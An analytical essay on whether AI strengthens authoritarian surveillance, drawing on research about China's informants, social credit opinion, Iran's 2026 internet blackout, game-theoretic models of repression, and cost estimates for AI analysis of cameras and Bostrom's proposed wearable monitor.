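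Acemoglu and Johnson argue that redirecting technology takes organised groups that can stand up to companies and governments. They expect no strong opposition in China soon, partly because they consider its AI surveillance increasingly effective. By their theory, a small group that already controls politics will choose technology that strengthens its control. This is close to Patel's view that AI multiplies the power people already have, and it suggests that the importance of institutions is reassuring only where the institutions are good.

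*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) complicates the idea that democracies will use AI well. The paper starts from the premise that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but can extend their reach, cut their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, from how officials justified each one to how they supervised it. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both, such as merged databases and reliance on safeguards that users could ignore.

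Two of their cases show that the sophistication of the AI may matter little. In Xinjiang, a police platform gathers biometric, medical, location and phone data about Uyghurs, but it uses simple rules, not machine learning, to mark people for detention. In Moscow, the authorities introduced facial recognition on the metro as a convenient way to pay, but by 2022 police had used the same software to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

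Sania and colleagues conclude that the type of regime is "not determinative". But they cannot conclude from their method that it is unimportant, because they looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam, after audits showed bias. This one case is weak evidence that democratic institutions matter more for removing harmful systems than for preventing them.

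### Culture and public attitudes

One cultural explanation of surveillance in China is that people there are used to it. In the eleventh century, a minister of the Song dynasty proposed dividing households into small groups and punishing members for one another's crimes, which would give neighbours a reason to spy. On Pei's account, this tradition achieved little by itself. He told WBUR that no Chinese government put the idea into practice nationwide until the Communist Party had the organisation to do it.

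Judging by opinion surveys, culture seems to play a larger role. Almost 80 per cent of Chinese respondents have supported the social credit system, a set of mostly local schemes that reward or punish people based on how trustworthy officials judge them to be. Penalties can include losing access to trains, loans or government jobs. By 2018, 43 cities had pilot schemes, most of which shared data between offices and made little use of advanced algorithms, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford University.

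This support depends partly on what people know. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment with 750 students at three Chinese universities. Some students read that the system punished offenders such as drunk drivers, some read that it punished critics of the government, some read both, and a control group read neither. Support averaged 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12 per cent, while learning about the benefits to public order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. The researchers also examined 646 state media reports on social credit. They found that 2.8 per cent were at all negative, and that only one of these touched on political repression, in a single sentence.

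On average, the students still supported the system after learning how officials could use it, so ignorance accounts for only part of its popularity. Many respondents in a separate nationwide survey hoped the system would make other people more trustworthy. Another experiment, described in URI's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026), found that opinions also depended on which kinds of behaviour the system monitored and how the media presented it.

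People object more as surveillance becomes more personal. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users in the spring of 2023. Respondents rated four kinds of monitoring from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), so 2.5 is the midpoint. Cameras scored about 3.35 in public places and about 3.30 in residential areas. Tracking the location of people's phones scored 2.7, and analysing their messages, searches and purchases scored 2.2. Telling respondents that the state used these tools to collect data on everyone, or to suppress dissent, reduced support further, especially for phones. The samples were mostly young and came from online survey panels, so the averages may not hold for the whole country.

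People's feelings show the same pattern. In an online experiment in mid-2023, 4,507 people in mainland China read one of nine versions of a story about an ordinary person called Xiao Zhang. Eight versions mentioned surveillance, censorship or both, and all eight reduced positive feelings such as happiness and security. Negative feelings such as anger and fear rose clearly in only three versions, all describing surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang personally. Readers also became much more critical when they imagined being Xiao Zhang than when they answered about their own lives. Some may have hidden their opinions, and others may have persuaded themselves that the state was watching somebody else.

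These experiments make it hard to explain Chinese surveillance by a settled cultural preference for it, because a paragraph of text would not shift a strong preference. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) told people in Russia, Germany, Turkey and the United States how governments might misuse digital tools, and found similar reactions.

It is less clear that disapproval restrains the state. Police officers told Chen and Zhan that location tracking had become their preferred tool, although the public likes it much less than cameras. Answering a survey is also much easier than resisting, which could mean leaving one's phone at home or joining a protest. The informants who sign up and report nothing are better evidence that attitudes can limit surveillance, because the government loses work it was counting on.

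### Complements or substitutes

Pei and Patel could agree on all these facts and still disagree about the future, because they differ on whether technology and organisation are complements or substitutes. Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, as with lorries and drivers, and substitutes if one can replace the other, as with email and post.

Let T be the amount of control that a state's technology could support, and S the amount that its staff and organisation could support. The extreme cases are:

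- perfect complements: control = min(T, S), the smaller of the two numbers
- perfect substitutes: control = T + S

The table applies both formulas to invented numbers.

| Situation | T | S | min(T, S) | T + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-organised state today | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Its technology improves tenfold | 100 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Half its staff then leave or refuse | 100 | 5 | 5 | 105 |
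| All its staff refuse | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Weakly organised state today | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| It imports the other state's original technology | 10 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

If the inputs are complements, a tenfold improvement in technology doesn't increase the well-organised state's control, because staff are already the bottleneck, and a mass refusal still brings the state down. If they are substitutes, its control rises more than fivefold, and losing half its staff barely reduces it. Patel and Amodei fear the second outcome. The last two rows fit Pei's claim about exports. With complements, the importer's control triples but reaches only 3, compared with the exporter's 10. With substitutes, it reaches 13, compared with the exporter's 20.

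Technology can still matter under complementarity. China's local police had no cameras for photographing crime scenes in the 1980s, and the country's advanced surveillance systems are only about fifteen years old. A state with many informants and almost no equipment would gain a great deal from its first computers under either formula. The two formulas give different forecasts once technology has caught up with staff.

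Reality probably lies between the extremes. Economists describe the range with a formula such as control = (T^ρ + S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is 1, control is the sum of the two inputs, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, control approaches the smaller of the two. When ρ is −1, the tenfold improvement in technology raises control from 5 to about 9.1, but no further improvement could raise it above 10 while staff remained at 10. The dispute is therefore partly about the value of ρ and whether AI is raising it.

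The answer also differs from task to task. Suppose a state's control equals its capacity for analysis or its capacity for action, whichever is smaller. Software and clerks can both do analysis, but only officers can act. If software supplies 2 units of analysis, clerks supply 8, and officers supply 10 units of action, control is 10. If AI raises the software's share to 100, control stays at 10 because officers still supply only 10 units of action. But the state no longer needs the clerks, and if it retrains them as officers who supply 8 more units of action, control rises to 18. Replacing people in one job can relieve a shortage in another, even if software can't do the second job.

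In China, digital technology has both complemented and replaced security staff. In 2022, the authorities used phone data to identify protesters and sent officers to visit them. Local officials have also misused COVID health codes to stop people from withdrawing money from their banks, which took far fewer staff than posting guards at every branch. The Chinese intelligence unit that replaced many teams of analysts with one office and an AI assistant is a clear case of substitution in desk work. Changes in police hiring after a force buys AI provide a more systematic test.

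### What AI agents could replace

The political scientist Valentin Weber thinks technology is starting to replace much of the labour that Pei describes. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Weber accepts that Chinese surveillance still depends on people and that intimidation works best when someone knocks on the door. He argues that this is because the technology has been passive. Cameras and phones could show officials where a person was but do little about it.

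AI agents could change that, for example by cancelling a dissident's train ticket or by blocking her from paying for transport while still letting her buy food. In March 2025 the Chinese company Lenovo introduced a city management system in which one AI directs other agents and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first two cities to adopt it, and people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber imagines a police officer telling such a system to prevent a repeat of a protest. The system would identify everyone who took part, bar them from public transport for two days, and warn their friends to avoid them. Officials would step in only if something unusual happened.

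That scenario is hypothetical, and Weber's account of the Lenovo system relies on Chinese media reports, which may describe it too favourably. Physical enforcement is less advanced. Police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid patrol robot in March 2025, but at the time of Weber's essay Chinese police robots could only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, not arrest anyone.

Pei says that people coordinate surveillance far better than technology does, but AI agents are suited to some of that work, such as passing instructions to many offices, checking who has complied and chasing late reports. Language models could also read posts and messages to gather much of what informants report about general opinion, but they would miss what people say only in person. Small Wars Journal's *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (2026), which discusses Iran, gives the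 example of a colleague who repeats a private joke. Agents could suspend a taxi driver's licence without a meeting between officials, but only in a state that already controls licences and has connected its records.

The yearbooks Pei used show how many informants local governments recruited, but not how much control the party would lose without them. If most informants report nothing, the party could dismiss many of them and lose little information, although people might then be less afraid of their neighbours. The system he studied had recruited informants for seventy years and had used advanced technology for about fifteen, so its heavy use of labour may reflect habit as well as need. His figures show that cameras and phone tracking had not made informants obsolete by the early 2020s, but they cannot show whether AI agents will.

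His argument for spreading surveillance among several agencies does not depend on the state of technology, and running all surveillance through one AI would put the information back in one place. Weber thinks this would help leaders, because they could watch events directly instead of relying on local officials who play down bad news. But *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, another *Journal of Democracy* essay, points out that officials and party loyalists have reasons to manipulate the measures such systems depend on.

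Better information would also not help a ruler who makes bad decisions. Pei thinks Xi Jinping misjudged the anger over lockdowns in 2022 partly because the people around him did not want to tell him how bad things were. Weber describes another failure in 2024, when tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling through the night to the city of Kaifeng. Officials could watch the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but the size of the craze surprised them, and they ended it abruptly once bicycles had clogged the highway.

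The same yearbooks could eventually help settle the question. If agents are replacing informants, counties that adopt agents should recruit fewer informants without losing track of the people on their watch lists. If agents and informants are complements, recruitment should hold steady or rise. Researchers can check this only if local officials keep publishing the numbers.

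## The case that digital technology also weakens rulers

Patel and Pei disagree about how much AI adds to a ruler's power, but both mainly describe how rulers use technology. Citizens have phones and computers too, and networks may help them find allies, expose officials and record abuses. A ruler who governs through automated systems may also come to believe false things about his country, which could hurt him even if his opponents never organised.

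### Finding out that others agree

People who dislike a government often do nothing because they don't know how many others dislike it too. This is the horizontal information problem. The vertical information problem, which Xu Xu studies, is that rulers don't know what individual citizens think. The economist Timur Kuran's 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, "Now Out of Never", showed how a protest that almost everyone would like to join can fail to start.

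Suppose ten people each have a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will join. The first person's threshold is zero, the second's is one, and so on up to nine. The first person protests, the second joins, and soon all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were two instead, the first would protest alone, although opinion in the group would be almost the same. Thresholds are private, so neither the government nor the protesters can tell which situation they are in. Kuran cites a survey in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the 1989 revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

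Social networks can help protesters by revealing discontent or by making it easier to agree on a time and place. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova tried to separate these effects in "Social Media and Protest Participation" (2020), a study of the Russian social network VK. Cities already prone to protest might have adopted VK sooner, so the economists relied on its early spread to the home towns of its founder's fellow students. They found that 10 per cent more users in a city raised the probability of a protest there in 2011 by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. Easier coordination seemed to explain this better than the spread of criticism, since VK appeared to increase support for the government.

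The political scientist Larry Diamond called digital tools "liberation technology" in a 2010 essay, though he also warned that governments were learning to censor and monitor them. Some long-run figures fit his hopes. *Disguised Repression*, by Pan, Xu and Xu, cites a count in which coups made up 33 per cent of changes of authoritarian regime between 1946 and 2000 but only 9 per cent between 2001 and 2017. In this century, mass movements have ended twice as many authoritarian governments as coups have. The internet is one possible reason for this shift, but coups may also have become rarer because the Cold War ended and foreign powers stopped sponsoring them.

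### Watching the watchers

The science fiction writer David Brin made a different case for openness in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought cameras would spread regardless, and that laws against them would mostly bind ordinary people because the powerful would go on watching in secret. He therefore wanted citizens to have the right to watch the powerful too. Bentham had similarly proposed opening his prison to the public.

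The security specialist Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that equal access to information does not make people equal. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a record on you and detain you, while you gain almost nothing by seeing his.

Brin's idea works best where someone independent can act on what citizens record. In May 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police department's first statement had described a medical incident. Her video discredited that account, and a jury later convicted Chauvin of murder. The same video would have achieved less in a country where the police controlled the courts and the press, although it might still have led to protests.

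### A ruler misled by his own systems

Preference falsification is Kuran's term for hiding one's opinions out of fear or social pressure. It protects the person who does it but deprives the ruler of information, because a regime that frightens everyone into showing support cannot tell its supporters from its enemies.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make it harder for autocrats to recognise their mistakes. They compare governments to machine-learning systems, because both act, examine the results and adjust. Democratic leaders learn from elections, courts and newspapers when they have gone wrong. Autocrats have fewer such sources and have often relied on statistics, which their subordinates falsify. An autocrat could use AI to try to get round dishonest subordinates, but someone would still have to choose what it looks for and what counts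 as success. In an autocracy, those choices are likely to reflect the leader's beliefs.

Suppose two towns have equal numbers of dissidents, but police have made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they looked harder in the first. A model trained on these records sends 60 per cent of the officers to the first town. Those officers make about 60 per cent of the next year's arrests, which appears to confirm the model. Democracies make this mistake too, but people whom their police single out can complain publicly or go to court. Automated censorship could similarly mislead the leadership by deleting complaints that would have warned it about a failing policy.

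The essay is partly a reply to Harari, who expects central databases to improve a dictator's decisions. But its main examples show people deceiving autocrats, not AI misleading anyone. In Wuhan, local officials concealed the first COVID cases from Beijing. Elsewhere in China, officials moved poor villagers into city flats to meet targets for reducing poverty. Such deception is a reason an autocrat might want AI.

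The outcome depends largely on whether people keep speaking frankly where software can read or hear them. If they do, a ruler could learn much more from a model that reads private messages than from his officials. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is pessimistic about the ruler's prospects because systems trained on frightened people learn from evasive and censored behaviour. A ruler who wants obedience also has to advertise the system, which leads people to reveal even less.

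A ruler with bad information may still stay in power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper published by the University of Chicago, models a dictator who ends up in an information bubble without any AI. Repression makes him safer in the short term, but it also means he would suffer more if he fell. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes. Those mistakes may kill large numbers of people, at home or abroad, while he remains in office.

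### What happens when the government moves early

People who argue for liberation technology often consider what a new tool does for protesters but not how the government will respond. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to study protesters and the government together.

Their model has two players, an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses an amount of preventive repression, *r*, which means finding, monitoring and disrupting opponents before they can mobilise. The opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. They choose simultaneously, so neither sees the other's decision, but prevention takes effect before any protest. The government stops the opposition from organising with probability S(*r*). If that fails, the opposition brings the government down with probability G(*p*).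 Therefore:

probability of downfall = [1 − S(*r*)] × G(*p*)

Each side gets 1 if it ends up with power and 0 if not, minus a penalty for its effort. Better technology, *t*, lowers the penalty for extra effort on both sides. For instance, phones help the opposition communicate and help the government locate people.

In this model, the government represses more when it expects a more active opposition, because it has more to prevent. The opposition organises less when it expects more repression, because its efforts are more likely to fail. Better technology therefore gives the government two reasons to repress more, since it makes repression easier for the government and organising easier for its opponents. The opposition can organise more easily, but it also faces a greater risk that the government will stop it at the outset.

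Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which S(*r*) = *r*, G(*p*) = *p*, and the costs are *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government's best choice is *r* = *tp*, and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Together these give *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), so the probability of downfall is *t*/(1 + *t*²)². The table shows some values.

| Technology, *t* | Chance that prevention succeeds | Opposition effort, *p* | Chance of downfall |
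|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.24 | 1% |

Technology endangers the government until *t* reaches about 0.58 and protects it after that. Optimists and pessimists could therefore both be right about different periods. But *t* has no unit, so nobody can look up which side of the turning point a real country is on.

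In every version of the model, better technology makes the government more likely to stop an opposition before it organises, and this result counts most against the optimists. It holds even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government sees the danger and represses more. In the simple version of that case, the chance of downfall rises to 25 per cent when *t* is 1, then falls to 16 per cent when *t* is 4. The government is still worse off because it spends more to survive, so it would prefer to block the technology altogether.

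This conclusion depends on the government being able to act first and knowing roughly whom to act against. If a protest spreads without an organising group, as Kuran's thresholds allow, the government has less to disrupt. The model also treats the government as a single player, with no officers who refuse orders and no rivals within the regime. And it assumes that more repression always makes prevention more likely to succeed, without making anyone angrier.

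That last assumption is doubtful because open repression often backfires, though governments can limit the damage. Pan and colleagues surveyed 1,065 people in China in 2022 about dissidents facing different charges. Respondents were less willing to act on behalf of a dissident charged with a non-political crime, and more willing to support the punishment. The researchers also found that, in a 2013 crackdown on online critics, those with more followers were more likely to face non-political charges. Disguising repression this way takes time and requires courts that people trust somewhat, so it is unlikely to work for everyone a government wants to silence.

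### Iran's protests and blackout

Iranians began protesting about the economy on 28 December 2025, and soon hundreds of thousands were demanding the overthrow of the regime. Iran already had many of the tools for preventive repression. According to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026), people had to register their phones and SIM cards to use mobile networks, and security cameras, including privately owned ones, sent live pictures to the government. Some protesters received texts telling them the authorities had noted their presence at illegal gatherings. Protests nevertheless spread to all 31 provinces. This shows that prevention can fail in a heavily monitored country, although one case cannot refute a model about probabilities.

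The Iranian government first slowed connections in particular districts, so that phones appeared to be online but hardly worked. On 8 January it cut off almost the whole country. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes this as arguably the most complete shutdown in history, extending to mobile phones, landlines and the domestic network the government had built as a substitute for the global internet. The report also describes people using a messaging app on the domestic network during the blackout, so parts of that network probably stayed up or came back early.

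Protesters gained most from technology that the state did not own. An Iranian activist quoted in The Straits Times' *How Musk's Starlink is helping Iranians pierce an internet blackout* (2026) estimated that the country had about 50,000 dishes for Starlink, a satellite internet service. Organisers used Starlink to communicate and tell the outside world about the killings, and many owners shared their connection with neighbours. Volunteers installed software for people who could not do it themselves. According to Filterwatch, the messaging app supported at least hundreds of thousands of users, and comments under state-approved news articles gave some people the settings for getting round the block. But a Starlink terminal cost more than $1,000 on the black market, and owners risked prison. The authorities jammed signals and searched rooftops with drones.

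The state gained time and secrecy. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) accused it of cutting the internet to hide the extent of its crimes. Officials and loyal media stayed online through special SIM cards and could tell their version of events while most Iranians could not answer. As connections returned, police used phone data and facial recognition to find people they believed had taken part, then interrogated them for hours. The systems also misidentified some people. The regime survived mainly because its forces were willing to kill. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*, the authorities acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and unconfirmed reports put the number in the tens of thousands.

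Iran's communications minister estimated that the blackout cost 5,000 billion tomans a day, which Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) converts to between $32 million and $38 million, depending on the exchange rate. Over about 20 days, that comes to between $640 million and $760 million. Businesses and workers bore most of this loss, but the state also loses money because it owns most of the telecommunications industry and collects less tax when companies fail. According to SBS, the government said that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks without a connection.

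These costs probably helped to end the January blackout. Prakash (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, expected them to force at least a limited reopening. The authorities restored text messages first, then domestic services and selected foreign ones such as Google Search. On 12 February, traffic was still at 59 per cent of its earlier level. Despite the costs, Iran cut the internet again from 28 February, when war with the United States and Israel began, until 26 May, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026). During that shutdown it began offering connections to selected businesses, and its Chamber of Commerce said 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. If enough companies can stay online, the government can keep everyone else offline for longer.

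Shutdowns are common elsewhere too. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counted at least 313 in 52 countries that year, a record. But shutdowns do not always work. In September 2025 Nepal's elected government blocked the main social networks, which added to public anger about corruption. Young people moved their discussions to Discord, a chat service. More than 70 people died in clashes with the police, and the prime minister resigned, as Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* recounts. Activists then used Discord to debate who should lead the country, and a former chief justice became interim prime minister. Nepal's block had left people other ways to communicate, whereas Iran cut nearly all communication and killed far more people.

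### What AI could do for citizens

Protesters as well as governments can now afford capable AI. It can translate witness statements, search leaked records, help check where a video was filmed, and write software to get around censorship. During Iran's blackout, people depended on volunteers with technical skills. An AI model on a laptop could give similar help to a whole street, but someone would need to have downloaded an open-weight model beforehand, because cutting off the internet also cuts off access to AI that runs on a company's computers.

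Citizens have already tried using surveillance tools against officials. During Hong Kong's protests in 2019, Colin Cheung built a facial recognition tool to identify police officers from photographs online. Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that officers later arrested Cheung and tried to unlock his phone by forcing his face in front of it. Cheung believed they had targeted him because of the tool. His software may have been as good as theirs, but the police had the power to arrest him and could use official identity photographs, while he had to find pictures of officers himself.

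AI may also save the government more labour than it saves the opposition. Software can replace the government analysts who read messages. The opposition can use AI agents to write leaflets for an entire city, but it still needs a crowd to turn up. In Dragu and Lupu's terms, AI could therefore make prevention easier by more than it makes protest easier.

Evidence of abuses may also become less persuasive. Prakash notes that Iran's blackout made it easier for the regime to dismiss real footage as deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. This excuse will become more believable as deepfakes improve, unless witnesses can prove where and when they recorded their footage.

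AI helps citizens most where the state's own systems are vulnerable. A central database of everyone's movements gives attackers a single target, and AI makes it easier to find flaws in software. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what they said were a billion people's records from a Shanghai police database. A leak like that could expose officials and informants, but it would also expose the people they had been watching.

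Dragu and Lupu point out that activists often understand a new technology before government departments do, so for a while it may help only the opposition. Iranian officials disagree about whether that period is over for satellite internet. The head of Iran's internet oversight body said the country disabled Starlink terminals in January. But in Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran's internet-control playbook* (2026), the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, warns that if Starlink keeps spreading, "in the next crisis we may be forced to cut electricity". He also worries about services that link ordinary phones directly to satellites, which would need no dish that a drone could find. These services could bypass the registration system that ties each phone to a name, but police could still use street cameras.

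## What it would take to watch everyone

Patel thinks the cost of human attention has kept governments from watching everyone, while Pei stresses that even China's surveillance system needs staff and repairs. One way to test the two views is to add up what universal surveillance would cost.

A government could make every person wear a monitor, run AI on existing cameras, or analyse the records people create when they phone, pay and send messages. In the United States, which has about 340 million people, a rough estimate of the yearly cost per person is $310 for wearable monitors, $100 for cameras and $5 for records. Even the monitors would take only about 1.5 per cent of federal spending. The cheaper designs miss more of what people do, and all three estimates leave out expenses that AI does not reduce.

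### Bostrom's wearable monitor

Nick Bostrom described the wearable monitor in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about preventing mass killing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons have not been a black ball, partly because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

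Ordinary policing could not cope with such a discovery. The materials would be everywhere, and the threat of punishment would not stop people who were willing to destroy civilisation whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. The police would have to notice anyone who began preparing an attack and reach them in time.

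In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the video to a monitoring station, a vast office complex staffed day and night. An officer there can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in spaces covered by other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers what else such a system could do.

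He claims only that if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, preventing it might require surveillance on this scale. He does not say that anyone should build such a system now, calls the existence of a black ball an open question, and offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments. But he writes in his summary for policymakers that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some cases the system would have to be in place before the invention appears. Some readers have understandably taken the paper for a recommendation.

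### Checking Bostrom's sum

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 a person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. In 2019, monitoring about 7.7 billion people at that price would have cost $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of world output, which was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The claim holds if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises the 2019 figure to about $135 trillion and lowers the share to 0.8 per cent. Output has since grown faster than population, and the share is now just under 1 per cent even at market rates.

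Countries differ widely from the average. In those where yearly output per person is below $1,000, $140 is more than 14 per cent of it, so rich countries would have to pay for much of a worldwide system.

The $140 is also a condition rather than an estimate, and Bostrom gives no breakdown of it. Patel's assumptions about security cameras allow a rough check. He supposes that an AI looks at one frame, or still picture, every ten seconds, that each frame takes 1,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost ten cents. Reading the pictures from one lens for sixteen waking hours a day would then cost $210 a year. But one frame every ten seconds is too few to follow someone's hands. At one frame a second, the cost rises to $2,100 a year for each lens, and Bostrom's tag has several. Bostrom's system would therefore cost well over $140 at present, even without counting the tags or the officers.

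The number of officers needed depends on how much the AI sends them. If it sent them one minute of each person's week, the monitoring stations would need about 3.5 million officers worldwide, each working forty hours a week. If it sent one minute of each person's day, they would need about 24 million.

Bostrom thinks the system could nevertheless save money, because it might nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce the cost of police, courts and prisons. This assumes that it works as intended and that governments do not respond by making more things illegal.

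### Objections to the wearable monitor

Many critics doubt that a government would use the system only against mass killers, and Bostrom shares the worry. He says the system could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's operation and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. Cryptography might enforce these rules, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. A government that controlled all the supposedly independent bodies could follow the rules and still use the system however it wanted.

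Other critics argue that surveillance is unnecessary. Cheap vaccines and protective equipment might stop an engineered virus without anyone watching laboratories or homes. A defender of Bostrom could reply that a technology is a black ball only if such defences fail. But this makes surveillance necessary largely by definition, and it leaves open whether any real technology would meet that definition.

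Surveillance might also fail to prevent the disaster. If one person could release a virus that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its population could give that person a refuge. Bostrom concludes that some cases would need strong global governance as well. That would raise Caplan's worry about a world government with no freer rival.

Bostrom's most troubling argument is about timing. A reliable system would take many years to build, but the warning before an attack might be only hours or days. Governments would therefore have to build it before they knew whether they needed it. He considers leaving it on standby, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might be safer than a hurried one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but a government also has less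 reason in calm times to accept strict limits on a system it wants.

### Reading every security camera

Patel's proposal to price AI analysis of existing cameras needs no new device. He starts with 100 million cameras in the United States, or one for every 3.4 people. The sum has two steps:

- 100 million cameras × 0.1 frames a second × 1,000 tokens a frame = 10 billion tokens a second
- 10 billion tokens × 31.5 million seconds in a year × $0.10 per million tokens = about $31.5 billion a year

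This comes to $315 a camera, or about $93 for each resident. The result depends heavily on the frame rate and the price of tokens. A blog post, *the falling cost of intelligence*, quotes 2 cents per million tokens for a small model in April 2025, while Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* gives $4 for text or images sent to Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model.

| Frames from each camera | At $0.02 per million tokens | At $0.10 | At $4 |
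|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $210 billion |
| One every 10 seconds | $6.3 billion | $31.5 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| One a second | $63 billion | $315 billion | $12.6 trillion |

The 2-cent price is for reading text, so the top left figure may be too optimistic for video. Taking fewer frames also risks missing important events. At an ordinary walking pace, a person covers about 14 metres in ten seconds and 84 metres in a minute. A camera that takes one frame every ten seconds will catch most people who walk the length of a street, while one that takes a frame a minute will miss many of them. If two people take two seconds to hand over a package, a camera taking one frame every ten seconds has a 20 per cent chance of capturing it.

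A government would probably pay to analyse only the frames in which something moves. Most cameras film an empty car park or a closed door for much of the day, and simple software can detect movement cheaply. If only 5 per cent of frames went to the language model, the yearly bill at Patel's price would fall from $31.5 billion to $1.6 billion. For half the original sum, the government could analyse one frame a second whenever something moved.

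Patel's calculation includes the tokens that go into the model but not the descriptions it writes. Xataka lists the output price of Opus 5.5 as $20 per million tokens, five times the input price. If a cheaper model had the same ratio and wrote 50 tokens about each frame, the descriptions would raise the bill by 25%.

Getting enough computing power may be harder than getting the money. Ten billion tokens a second is about 26 quadrillion a month. Google said in October 2025 that all its services together were processing 1.3 quadrillion a month, a twentieth as much. AI companies have added a lot of computing power since then, but an order this large could still raise the market price on which Patel bases his cost estimate.

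### How quickly the price could fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year. The researchers found the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five standard tests at different dates. The tests covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, but not how well AI understands video from a dirty camera at night.

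The price also fell unevenly, by 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The price of matching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reached it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate may fit Patel's calculation better, because he assumes a cheap model that does a fairly undemanding job. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separately estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, also from benchmarks.

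| Yearly fall in price | Patel's starting cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $31.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $190 million | $14 million |
| 4.7-fold | $31.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $300 million |

Even at the slower rate, a city police force could afford to run AI on its own cameras within a few years. But the market price may not show the true cost, since investors have been paying for some of the AI companies' losses. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also pointed out that a benchmark score leaves out the retries, checks and human approval that real work needs, and that the cost of those probably falls more slowly. In surveillance, these steps include having someone decide whether an alert deserves a visit.

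### Fourteen million watchers

The same job would be almost impossible with people alone. If each watcher covered 100 residents, the United States would need 3.4 million watchers on duty at any moment. Each round-the-clock post needs 4.2 people, so the total would be about 14 million, or one resident in 24. That is more than seven times the Stasi's full-time staff relative to population, and nearly twenty times the number of US police officers.

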